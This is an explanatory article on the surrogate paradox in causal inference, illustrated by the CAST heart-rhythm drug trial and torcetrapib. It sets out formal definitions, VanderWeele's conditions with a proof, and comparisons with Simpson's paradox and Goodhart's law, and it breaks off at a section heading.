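# The surrogate paradox in causal inference: when improving a surrogate outcome makes the true outcome worse

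## Surrogate outcomes and the heart-rhythm drugs that raised mortality

A surrogate outcome is one that researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. For example, a trial of a new blood-pressure drug may record blood pressure after two months, although the drug is meant to prevent a stroke ten years later. The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and people with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. The name comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what an action causes rather than what merely accompanies it. The best-known case is medical, but the same logic applies in other fields. Developers of AI systems, for instance, rely on a surrogate when they choose a new version by its test scores.

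### Why trials use surrogates

A trial that measures deaths, strokes or blindness has to follow many people for a long time. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) gives the example of finasteride, a drug then being tested to prevent prostate cancer. The investigators might have needed more than 50,000 men if they had counted symptomatic disease or deaths. They counted cancers found on biopsy instead, and needed about a third as many men.

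Blood pressure is probably the most familiar surrogate, used in place of stroke. Cancer trials use tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival, and HIV trials have used the CD4 count (the number of a kind of immune cell that the virus destroys) as a surrogate for AIDS and death. The evidence for these surrogates is very uneven. According to *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs, trials of many different drugs have shown a lower risk of stroke when systolic blood pressure comes down. But according to Fleming and DeMets, several HIV trials showed that a drug's effect on the CD4 count did not capture its whole effect on AIDS illnesses and deaths.

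They were wary even of blood pressure as a surrogate. Large trials had shown that low-dose diuretics, an old class of drug, lowered blood pressure and prevented strokes and heart attacks. They argued that a new class might lower blood pressure just as well but do harm in some way nobody had thought to look for. The FDA, however, now accepts blood pressure as a surrogate outcome for hypertension drugs, whatever their mechanism.

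Even when the surrogate is a good one, a trial that relies on it can miss harms. A trial just large and long enough to detect a change in blood pressure will often be too small and short to detect a rare or delayed harm. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, list this among the main limitations of such trials. They also cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials have a surrogate as their primary outcome. The range is wide because fields and definitions differ.

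### What regulators accept

US law recognises two grades of surrogate, according to the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. A surrogate can support a traditional approval if strong evidence shows that it predicts clinical benefit. The current table includes blood pressure and the amount of HIV in the blood in this grade. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, such as the clearing of amyloid plaques from the brain in Alzheimer's disease, can support an accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs against serious conditions. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to check that the benefit is real.

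The FDA uses both routes regularly. Between 2010 and 2012 it approved 45% of new drugs based on a surrogate. Accelerated approvals are a small part of the total. ICER's *Strengthening the FDAs Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) counts 278 from 1992 to 2021, and the FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 up to June 2025.

Cancer drug approvals increasingly rest on weaker surrogates. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports on a study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 FDA approvals of adult cancer drugs. In 2006–2010, 40% of approvals rested on trials whose main outcome was overall survival, and 10% on trials that measured response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink. In 2021–2025, 18.7% rested on survival and 42.6% on response rate. Most approvals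 based on surrogates were regular ones, without the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval would have required.

As safeguards, the FDA revises its table of surrogates every six months and leaves out any surrogate used for an accelerated approval if confirmatory trials then failed to show the expected benefit. It also warns companies that a surrogate suitable for one drug and one group of patients may not be suitable for another. This warning states the central problem with surrogates, and a few tools from causal inference make it precise.

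### Causal effects, randomisation and diagrams

Let A be the treatment, with A = 1 for a person who gets it and A = 0 for one who does not. Let S be the surrogate and Y the true outcome, both scored so that higher is better. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), which are the values Y would take with and without the treatment. We can observe only one of them, because each person either gets the treatment or does not. The surrogate's potential values, S(1) and S(0), are defined in the same way.

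The average causal effect of the treatment on the outcome is the mean of the difference over the whole population:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for "the average of". If Y is 1 for a patient who survives the year and 0 for one who dies, an average causal effect of −0.05 means that treating everyone would cost five more lives per hundred patients than treating no one.

Comparing people who happen to take a drug with people who don't will not, in general, give this number. Doctors may prescribe the drug to sicker patients, who would have died more often anyway. Randomisation gets round the problem. When a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the toss has no connection with anyone's potential outcomes, so the treated group is a fair sample of the Y(1) values and the untreated group a fair sample of the Y(0) values. Apart from chance, then,

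E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]

and the right-hand side contains only averages that the investigators can compute. The same holds with S in place of Y.

Causal diagrams show which variables affect which. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. The hopeful picture behind every surrogate is a chain:

A → S → Y

There may also be unmeasured background factors, U, that affect both the surrogate and the outcome:

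S ← U → Y

Here U is a common cause of S and Y, so it can make them rise and fall together even if S has no effect on Y.

A hypothetical example shows how irregular heartbeats can predict death without causing it. Suppose that half of all heart patients have badly damaged heart muscle. Of these, 80% have frequent irregular beats and 10% die within a year. Among the other half, 20% have frequent irregular beats and 2% die within a year. If the irregular beats don't affect the risk of death in either group, 8.4% of the patients with them die, compared with 3.6% of those without, so the beats look like a serious danger. But a drug that only eliminated the irregular beats would save no lives.

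A randomised trial does not solve this problem, because randomising A removes every arrow into A but leaves the arrows into S. A patient's surrogate still depends on the state of the heart, age and other illnesses. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* that a common cause can distort the relation between surrogate and outcome despite randomisation, because investigators measure the surrogate after treatment. A trial that measures both S and Y therefore gives the causal effects of A on S and of A on Y, but the relation between S and Y within the trial remains a correlation.

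### The antiarrhythmic drugs

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many patients afterwards have extra beats, in which the lower chambers contract before they have filled. These beats worried cardiologists in the 1970s and 1980s because they can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes unless someone shocks the heart. Fleming and DeMets report that ventricular arrhythmia was associated with almost four times the risk of cardiac death. Suppressing the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

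Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed extra heartbeats very well. The FDA approved all three for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took the drugs, although no trial had yet tested whether suppressing the extra beats reduced deaths.

There had been warnings. In a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a related drug, nine of 49 treated patients died, compared with one patient on placebo. The investigators put the difference down to chance, the maker dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results stayed unpublished until 1993, according to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*. A 1983 systematic review of trials of such drugs found no evidence that they reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having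 a heart attack*.

Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of how the FDA came to accept the suppression of extra heartbeats as a surrogate outcome. In Holman's account, the FDA and the drug companies held a conference to settle whether trials should count deaths or could count extra beats. The cardiologist who led the panel had company funding and cut off critical discussion. The FDA accepted the surrogate, though several of its own staff acknowledged that suppressing extra beats did not guarantee a benefit to patients. Leefmann assumes this history is correct for the sake of his argument and does not check it independently.

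The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the drugs in patients who had survived a heart attack and had six or more extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. It began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, which planned to enrol 4,400 patients, according to the trial's registration in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Before randomising anyone, the investigators tried the drugs on each patient without blinding and used a portable heart monitor to check whether the extra beats were suppressed. Only patients who had responded to a drug entered the second stage, in which they were randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

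This design tested the surrogate under favourable conditions, because the investigators randomised only patients in whom the drugs had already suppressed the arrhythmia. Nobody could therefore blame a bad result on the drugs' failure to suppress it.

By 30 March 1989 the centres had recruited 2,309 patients and randomised 1,727 of them: 1,455 to encainide, flecainide or placebo, and 272 to moricizine or placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that, over an average follow-up of ten months, patients on encainide or flecainide were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The ratio was 3.6 for arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, which the drugs were meant to prevent. The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in April. The table gives these counts and the final death count from NEJM Journal Watch's summary.

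| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, preliminary | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause, preliminary | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from any cause, final | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

According to the final figures, the drugs caused about one extra death over ten months for every 21 patients who took them, and the investigators could not identify why.

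The evidence against moricizine is weaker. The investigators continued to compare it with placebo until August 1991, when they stopped early because of excess deaths in the first 14 days of treatment. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) summarises the longer-term results, with 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on the drug and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. The early deaths are good evidence of harm, and the long-term figures mostly show that there was no benefit to offset it.

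The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is much less certain. The journalist Thomas Moore estimated in *Deadly Medicine* (1995) that antiarrhythmic drugs caused more than 50,000 deaths in two years. A crude calculation from CAST gives a lower figure. If 200,000 users a year had each faced the same excess risk as the trial's patients for ten months, the drugs would have killed about 10,000 of each year's users. But many users were not much like the trial's patients, and Moore's figure covers antiarrhythmic drugs in general.

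In *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide and Encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) looked for excess deaths from the two drugs in national statistics and found no sign of them. Coronary death rates fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no rise when sales of the drugs peaked in 1987 and 1988 and no sudden drop when sales collapsed after CAST. Anderson and colleagues calculated that an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have been clearly visible.

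That is a good reason not to repeat Moore's number as a fact, but the test could have missed deaths caused by the new drugs. By the paper's own sales figures, prescriptions for the whole class of drugs that includes encainide and flecainide fell slightly in the two years before CAST, which suggests that the new drugs were partly replacing older ones. If the older drugs were also dangerous, switching patients to the new ones would hardly have changed the national rate. At least one of the older drugs probably was dangerous. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of six trials in which quinidine, given for a different rhythm disorder, raised mortality from 0.8% to 2.9%.

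The size of the toll doesn't affect the logical point. Let S be freedom from extra beats and Y survival. The reasoning behind the prescriptions then had two premises and a conclusion:

1. A raises S.
2. S goes with Y.
3. Therefore A raises Y.

CAST's investigators had confirmed the first premise in each patient before randomisation, and years of epidemiology supported the second. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that after one year 95% of patients on placebo were alive, compared with 90% of those on the drugs. Both premises were true but the conclusion was false, so the inference was invalid, and measuring the extra beats more accurately would not have fixed it.

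## What the surrogate paradox is and what rules it out

CAST showed in 1989 that a drug can improve a surrogate and still kill patients. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) gave the first general definition of this kind of failure and named it the surrogate paradox. Later authors kept the name but changed the definition, and the changes affect which cases count as paradoxes and what evidence could rule them out.

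### Definitions of the paradox

Chen and colleagues define the surrogate paradox by three effects: the treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate value improves the true outcome, and yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. All three are average causal effects. The second means that the outcome would improve on average if everyone's surrogate value were raised and nothing else were changed. The definition also covers reversed cases, such as a treatment that lowers a helpful surrogate but improves the outcome. A surrogate is consistent if the paradox does not occur, so that the sign of the treatment's effect on the surrogate gives the sign of its effect on the true outcome.

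It may seem that two positive effects in a row must add up to a positive effect. In the simplest case they do. Let S be 1 for a good surrogate value and 0 for a bad one, and suppose that the treatment affects the outcome only through S and that S and Y have no common causes. Then the effects multiply:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = [P(S=1 | A=1) − P(S=1 | A=0)] × [E(Y | S=1) − E(Y | S=0)]

If a drug gives 20 more patients in every hundred a good surrogate value, and a good value raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, the drug saves two lives per hundred patients.

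Background factors U spoil this. Among people with background u, let d(u) be the effect of the treatment on the chance of a good surrogate value, and let e(u) be the effect of a good surrogate value on the outcome. The multiplication now holds only within each background group, and the overall effect is an average of products:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[d(U) e(U)] = E[d(U)] × E[e(U)] + Cov[d(U), e(U)]

Cov, the covariance, is positive if d and e tend to be high in the same people and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. The two premises in Chen and colleagues' definition make the product of averages positive, but they don't limit the covariance. If the treatment improves the surrogate in people who gain little from a better value and worsens it in people who gain a lot, the covariance can be negative enough to outweigh the product. This can happen even in a perfectly randomised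 trial, with a surrogate that helps and a drug with no side effects.

In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele changed the second premise to require only a positive association between surrogate and outcome, meaning that people with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes, for whatever reason. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues also use this version, which suits medical practice better because trials randomise treatments, not surrogate values. In CAST, for example, investigators could assign patients to flecainide, but they had no way to set a patient's number of extra beats while leaving the heart otherwise unchanged.

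Whether CAST is an example depends on the definition. It meets the association-based definition because patients with ventricular arrhythmia died more often. It meets the causal one only if suppressing extra beats would itself have prolonged life, and CAST gave no evidence of that. Neither definition includes the other, because confounding can also make a surrogate with a helpful effect be associated with worse outcomes. But hardly anyone would pick such a surrogate, so in practice the association-based definition covers more of the cases that could mislead someone.

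Averages can also conceal harm. Suppose that every patient with some cancer lives 24 months without treatment, and that a new drug makes half of them die at 12 months and the other half live to 60. Mean survival rises from 24 months to 36, while the chance of living for 18 months falls from 100% to 50%. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, therefore replaced averages with distributional causal effects. At any level y, the distributional causal effect on the outcome is

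P(Y(1) > y) − P(Y(0) > y)

which is the change in the chance of doing better than y. If it is never negative at any level, the average effect cannot be negative either, but the cancer example shows that the converse fails. Distributions are also more natural for outcomes that have an order but no real unit, such as a five-point disability scale, where a mean depends on treating the steps as equal.

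*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) defines the paradox by the share of people harmed, because even a distribution describes a population rather than the individuals in it. The harm rate on the surrogate is the share of people whose surrogate value is worse with the treatment than without it, P(S(1) < S(0)), and the harm rate on the outcome is P(Y(1) < Y(0)). Under the paper's first definition, the individual surrogate paradox is present if the treatment worsens the surrogate for at most a share c₁ of people and raising the surrogate worsens the outcome for at most a share c₂, but the treatment worsens the outcome for a share greater than c₁ + c₂.

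They illustrate it with warfarin, a drug that prevents clots. If stroke is the surrogate and survival the outcome, warfarin can lower most patients' risk of stroke and still kill some of them by causing bleeding. In an artificial example with c₁ = c₂ = 0, the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, a better surrogate value harms nobody, and the treatment improves the outcome by 3 percentage points on average. Yet it harms 23.5% of people, and the average is positive only because it helps 26.5%.

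Ma and colleagues then found that, when the surrogate S and the outcome Y are both binary, knowing c₂ does not narrow the range of harm rates compatible with a trial's data. A simpler second definition therefore omits c₂. Under this definition, the paradox is present if the treatment can harm at most a share c₁ of people on S but harms more than that share on Y.

The individual version is the most demanding standard for a surrogate. If a treatment harms nobody, its average effect cannot be negative in the whole population or in any subgroup. A non-negative average effect in the whole population does not rule out a negative one among women, say, or patients over 80. The individual version is also the hardest to apply, because no one ever observes the same person both with and without the treatment. Decisions about whether to license a drug or adopt a policy usually depend on the average effect,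 and the conditions below concern that effect.

### Useless surrogates, Simpson's paradox and Goodhart's law

A paradoxical surrogate is a worse problem than an uninformative one. If eye colour were the surrogate for survival, a treatment's effect on it would give no guidance, but people could see that eye colour isn't associated with survival and would know not to rely on it. In the surrogate paradox, the surrogate is associated with the true outcome, yet a person who relies on it does worse than one who ignores it.

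Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, measure both cases on the same scale. They use the effect on a rescaled surrogate to predict each person's effect on the outcome. The surrogate's utility is how much this reduces the squared error compared with predicting no effect, so ignoring the surrogate always has a utility of zero. Suppose a drug shortens everyone's life by one year. Predicting no effect gives a squared error of 1. A surrogate that predicts a gain of one year is wrong by two years, which gives a squared error of 4, so its utility is 1 − 4 = −3.

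A surrogate can also mislead in the opposite direction, when a treatment worsens the surrogate but improves the true outcome. Developers then abandon a treatment that would have helped patients. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues consider it more dangerous when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the true outcome.

Simpson's paradox is a different kind of reversal, in which an association found within subgroups changes direction when the subgroups are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* discusses a treatment that is associated with better results among men and among women but not in the two groups together. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90% in men and from 20% to 30% in women. If 20 men and 80 women take it, while 80 men and 20 women do not, 42% of the treated recover and 68% of the untreated. The drug looks harmful because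 most of the people who take it are women, who recover less often than men with or without it.

Randomisation removes this problem. With equal numbers of men and women in each arm, 60% of treated patients recover and 50% of untreated ones. The surrogate paradox can still occur in a randomised trial, because it concerns the inference from the treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on the true outcome, and that inference can be wrong even when the trial has estimated both effects correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Prospective and retrospective causal inferences based on the potential outcome framework*, treat Simpson's paradox and the surrogate paradox as separate problems, with one set of criteria for choosing which confounders to adjust for and another for choosing surrogates. The two can occur together, because a surrogate may be associated with worse outcomes at every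 level of a background factor but with better outcomes in the population as a whole. This Simpson reversal between the surrogate S and the outcome Y can create the misleading association on which a surrogate paradox depends.

People in machine learning are most likely to compare the surrogate paradox to Goodhart's law. *On the strength of goodhart's law* gives the usual wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law covers several mechanisms, most of which involve selection or pressure. Suppose that a measure is the sum of the true goal and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. Candidates who score two points above average on the measure will be, on average, only one point above average on the goal, because high scorers also tend to have had lucky noise. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* calls this regressional Goodhart.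 Selecting on the measure still improves the goal, but by less than the scores suggest. In extremal Goodhart, the relation between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values of the measure, beyond the range previously observed.

The surrogate paradox needs neither selection nor extreme values. It concerns whether we can infer the sign of a fixed treatment's effect on the true outcome from the sign of its effect on the surrogate. Flecainide at an ordinary dose would have had the same effect on CAST's patients even if nobody had set a target for extra heartbeats. The most similar form of Goodhart's law is causal Goodhart, in which intervening on a measure changes its relation to the goal because the causal path between them is indirect. But Goodhart's law only requires the measure to become a less reliable guide to the goal, whereas in the surrogate paradox the true outcome itself must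 get worse.

Both ideas are relevant when someone applies a series of increasingly strong interventions. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk about the metrics used to train and evaluate AI systems, points out that a correlation does not establish whether gains in the surrogate will keep improving the target as optimisation pressure grows. Each intervention in the series can be checked for a surrogate paradox, and the eleventh may produce one even if the first ten did not.

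### A theorem that excludes the paradox

VanderWeele's Proposition 3 gives conditions under which a treatment cannot lower the outcome on average. Ma and colleagues describe them as more general than the earlier conditions of Chen and colleagues and of Ju and Geng. Let A be randomised, and let U stand for the common causes of S and Y. The conditions are:

- E(Y | a, s, u) is non-decreasing in a and in s, for every u.
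- P(S > s | a, u) is non-decreasing in a, for every s and every u.

The first condition has two parts. Among people with the same background and surrogate value, those who got the treatment must do at least as well on average as those who did not. Among people with the same background and treatment, those with better surrogate values must do at least as well as those with worse ones. The second condition is distributional monotonicity within each background group, meaning that the treatment does not reduce the chance that a person exceeds any given level of the surrogate.

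Distributional monotonicity requires the treatment to shift the whole distribution of surrogate values upwards, but it allows some people's values to fall. *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) calls this a weak monotonic effect, and uses "monotonic effect" for one that lowers nobody's value. The individual version implies the distributional one, but nobody can check whether the individual version holds.

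The proof starts by writing the average outcome under treatment a as a sum over backgrounds and surrogate values:

E[Y(a)] = Σᵤ P(u) Σₛ E(Y | a, s, u) P(s | a, u)

Randomisation justifies this step because it makes E[Y(a)] equal to the average outcome in arm a and gives both arms the same mix of backgrounds, so P(u) does not depend on a. The treatment therefore appears in two terms, the outcome term E(Y | a, s, u) and the surrogate distribution P(s | a, u). The proof changes a from 0 to 1 in one term at a time.

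**Step 1: the outcome term.** Keep the untreated distribution of the surrogate and replace the untreated outcomes with the treated ones. This gives a hybrid quantity H:

H = Σᵤ P(u) Σₛ E(Y | 1, s, u) P(s | 0, u)

The first condition implies that E(Y | 1, s, u) is at least E(Y | 0, s, u) for every s and u. The weights are probabilities, so none is negative, and therefore H ≥ E[Y(0)].

**Step 2: the distribution of the surrogate.** Now replace P(s | 0, u) with P(s | 1, u). Fix a background u and write g(s) for E(Y | 1, s, u). If the surrogate has levels s₀ < s₁ < … < sₖ, then

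Σₛ g(s) P(s | a, u) = g(s₀) + Σⱼ [g(sⱼ) − g(sⱼ₋₁)] × P(S ≥ sⱼ | a, u)

where j runs from 1 to k. The right-hand side gives everyone the outcome of the lowest level and then adds the gain from each further step, multiplied by the share of people who get that far. The first condition makes every gain zero or positive. The second makes each of those shares at least as large with the treatment as without it. The sum therefore cannot fall when a goes from 0 to 1. Averaging over backgrounds gives E[Y(1)] ≥ H, and so

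E[Y(1)] ≥ H ≥ E[Y(0)]

which is the result. If the surrogate is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. VanderWeele and Robins prove the general form of the argument with integration by parts.

As a numerical example of the second step, suppose the surrogate has three levels and one-year survival is 60%, 70% and 90% at the low, middle and high levels, with or without the drug. Without the drug, 50% of patients reach at least the middle level and 20% reach the high one. With the drug, these figures are 70% and 30%. Survival is then 60 + 10 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.2 = 69% without the drug and 60 + 10 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3 = 73% with it, so the drug saves four lives per hundred patients.

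The proof also works if Y is 1 for a person whose outcome exceeds some level y and 0 for everyone else. If the conditions hold for this new outcome at every y, the treatment does not lower the chance of exceeding any level, which also rules out the distributional paradox. The proof does not require the surrogate to affect the outcome. It uses only the average outcome among people with a given surrogate value, so it can cover a blood marker that tracks a disease without influencing it.

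Ma and colleagues show that VanderWeele's conditions do not rule out the individual paradox, because the treatment can harm some members of a background group and help others while the group's average stays level or rises.

### How the paradox gets past the conditions

CAST found that the drugs lowered survival, so unless this result was due to chance, at least one of the conditions must have been false for these drugs. The conditions can fail in three ways.

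**A harmful direct effect.** The average E(Y | a, s, u) may fall when a goes from 0 to 1. Patients on the drug then do worse than untreated patients with the same background and surrogate value, because the drug harms them in some way that doesn't involve the surrogate.

**Confounding.** The same average may fall as s rises when u is fixed. Better surrogate values then go with worse outcomes among comparable people, and U creates the positive association in the whole population. If the surrogate has no effect on the outcome, as in the hypothetical case where irregular heartbeats were only a sign of damaged muscle, confounding can make a useless treatment look useful, but it cannot by itself make the treatment harmful.

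**Distributional monotonicity** fails if, for some level s and some background u, the treatment makes the surrogate less likely to exceed s. The average surrogate value can still rise if large gains in some people outweigh losses in others. The losses may fall on the people, or in the range of surrogate values, where the surrogate most affects the true outcome.

The paradox occurs only if at least one of these conditions fails, but a failure does not guarantee it. In the three-level example, suppose that the drug also has a toxic effect that lowers survival by three percentage points at every level of the surrogate. This violates the first condition, but survival falls by three points in step 1 of the proof and rises by four in step 2, so the drug still saves one life per hundred patients. If the toxic effect lowers survival by six points instead, survival falls by two points overall and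 the paradox appears, even though the surrogate results are the same in both cases.

Violations can also offset one another. A treatment that lowers the surrogate in one group of patients does no damage there if lower values are better for that group. A violation is therefore a reason to compare its size with the benefit through the surrogate. Almost every drug has side effects, so it would be a mistake to reject a surrogate just because one can imagine some.

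Ju and Geng looked for a tighter condition. For their distributional version they give one that is sufficient and prove that it is "almost necessary". They also show that common statistical models, including generalised linear models and Cox's model for survival times, can make the sign of the effect on the outcome follow from the sign of the effect on the surrogate, even with unobserved confounders. The simplest linear model shows how this can happen:

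S = b₀ + b₁A + b₂U + noise
Y = c₀ + c₁S + c₂U + noise

Here the treatment adds the same amount b₁ to the surrogate whatever the value of U, and each unit of S adds the same amount c₁ to the outcome. The treatment's effect on the outcome is b₁ × c₁, so it is positive when b₁ and c₁ are both positive. The equations leave out any interaction between A and U or between S and U, and any direct effect of A on Y. These omissions rule out, by assumption, every route to the paradox except a negative c₁, which confounding could hide. Fitting such a model and finding no sign of the paradox therefore doesn't test whether the omissions were right.

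### Why data alone cannot confirm the conditions

VanderWeele's conditions do not include the average effect of the treatment on the surrogate, which is the only thing a surrogate trial measures. If the conditions hold, the treatment does not lower the outcome, whatever the trial's result. The trial becomes useful when the direction of the effect on the surrogate is in doubt. It can settle that direction if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, higher surrogate values never lower the outcome, and the treatment shifts the surrogate's distribution in the same direction in every background group. Under these premises, if the trial shows that the treatment raises the surrogate's average, the shift must be upwards, and the treatment does not lower the outcome. If the trial shows a lower average, the treatment does not raise the outcome. The premises themselves need support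 from outside the trial, which gives no information about whether the treatment also affects the outcome directly.

They cannot come entirely from data, because U is unmeasured. Checking whether E(Y | a, s, u) rises with s for every u would require comparing patients with the same u, and investigators cannot identify those patients. Adjusting for age, sex and earlier illnesses helps, but there may always be another common cause.

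Data can sometimes refute a set of assumptions. VanderWeele and Robins give the example of smoking, high cholesterol and cardiovascular disease. Suppose that smoking never protects anyone against the disease, and that cholesterol and the disease have no hidden common cause after adjustment for known factors such as stress. Smokers should then have at least as much disease as non-smokers with the same cholesterol and stress levels. If they have less, at least one of the assumptions is false. Finding more disease among smokers doesn't rule out a hidden common cause, because many forms of confounding would produce the same pattern.

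Several authors have therefore looked for conditions that do not involve U. The proof above still holds without U, as long as the remaining averages and probabilities behave as required. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions of this kind: higher surrogate values go with better outcomes in each arm, the treatment shifts the surrogate's whole distribution upwards, and treated people do better than untreated people with the same surrogate value. The conditions in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) also involve only observed data. Ma and colleagues explain the sense in which these 2016 conditions are "almost necessary": if the data do not meet them, a process with the paradox could have produced exactly the same data.

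Such conditions can be tested only in a study that recorded the true outcome. But if that study was randomised, it already gives the treatment's effect on the true outcome without needing a surrogate. The conditions are therefore useful mainly for later decisions about a new treatment or a new group of patients for which only the surrogate is available. Whoever makes such a decision has to assume that the new treatment resembles the old one in the respects that matter, including any harm it does other than through the surrogate.

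## When the treatment harms the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate

A drug that lowers cholesterol may also raise blood pressure, and both changes affect a patient's risk of a heart attack. If cholesterol is the surrogate, any harm from the higher blood pressure counts as a direct effect of the drug, even though it may involve many intermediate steps.

### The controlled direct effect

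To define a direct effect, imagine fixing both the treatment and the surrogate. Let Y(a, s) be the outcome a person would have if we gave them treatment a and also set their surrogate to s. The controlled direct effect at level s is

CDE(s) = E[Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)]

The controlled direct effect of a cholesterol drug is the difference in survival between everyone taking the drug and no one taking it, with everyone's cholesterol held at the same level s in both cases. Any such difference must come from something the drug does other than change cholesterol.

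The controlled direct effect can depend on the level at which the surrogate is held fixed. Suppose a drug is toxic mainly to patients with a poor surrogate value. Among them, 80% survive without the drug and 70% with it, while among patients with a good value, 90% survive without it and 89% with it. The controlled direct effect is −10 percentage points at the poor level and −1 at the good one, so no single number can be subtracted from the total effect to find the part that passes through the surrogate. Natural direct and indirect effects avoid this problem by setting each person's surrogate to the value it would have had with the drug or without it.

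If U includes every common cause of S and Y, VanderWeele's first condition implies that the controlled direct effect is zero or positive at every level of the surrogate in every background group.

### Pearl's linear model

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, commented on VanderWeele's paper in 2013. His comment included a linear model, which makes the arithmetic of direct effects easy to follow:

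S = γA + noise
Y = αA + βS + noise

The two noise terms are independent, so nothing confounds S and Y. Here γ is the effect of the treatment on the surrogate and β is the effect of the surrogate on the outcome. The controlled direct effect is α, whatever the level of S. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the total effect:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = α + βγ

Suppose the treatment raises the surrogate by one unit (γ = 1), which raises the outcome by 0.5 (β = 0.5). The treatment also lowers the outcome by 0.8 through a route that bypasses the surrogate (α = −0.8). The total effect is then −0.3, even though both links that people can see, from treatment to surrogate and from surrogate to outcome, are positive.

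Neither link depends on α. If α were zero, both would look the same and the treatment would raise the outcome by 0.5.

### Torcetrapib

Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib probably did harm in this way. People whose blood carries more cholesterol in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles and less in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles tend to have fewer heart attacks. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into other kinds, including LDL. A drug that blocks CETP should therefore raise HDL cholesterol and lower LDL cholesterol.

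Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, report a trial that tested whether torcetrapib prevented heart disease. They randomly assigned 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk to atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%. But patients taking torcetrapib had major cardiovascular events at 1.25 times the rate of those taking atorvastatin alone (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44), and died at 1.58 times the rate (1.14 to 2.19).

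The trial ended early, in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021) breaks the deaths down by cause. Cardiovascular disease killed 49 patients on torcetrapib and 35 on atorvastatin alone, and other causes killed 40 and 20. Those other causes included infections, which killed nine patients on torcetrapib and none on atorvastatin alone, and cancer, which killed 24 and 14.

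Torcetrapib's developers mainly wanted to raise HDL cholesterol, but it is doubtful whether doing so protects anyone. Nurmohamed and colleagues point out that gene variants that change only HDL show no association with heart disease. If they are right, β is close to zero with HDL as the surrogate, and torcetrapib exemplifies the paradox only in the association-based sense.

The case is much clearer with LDL cholesterol as the surrogate. Genetic studies and trials of several drug classes show that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter, yet patients taking it had more cardiovascular events, so the harm almost certainly came by another route.

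### Evidence for off-target effects

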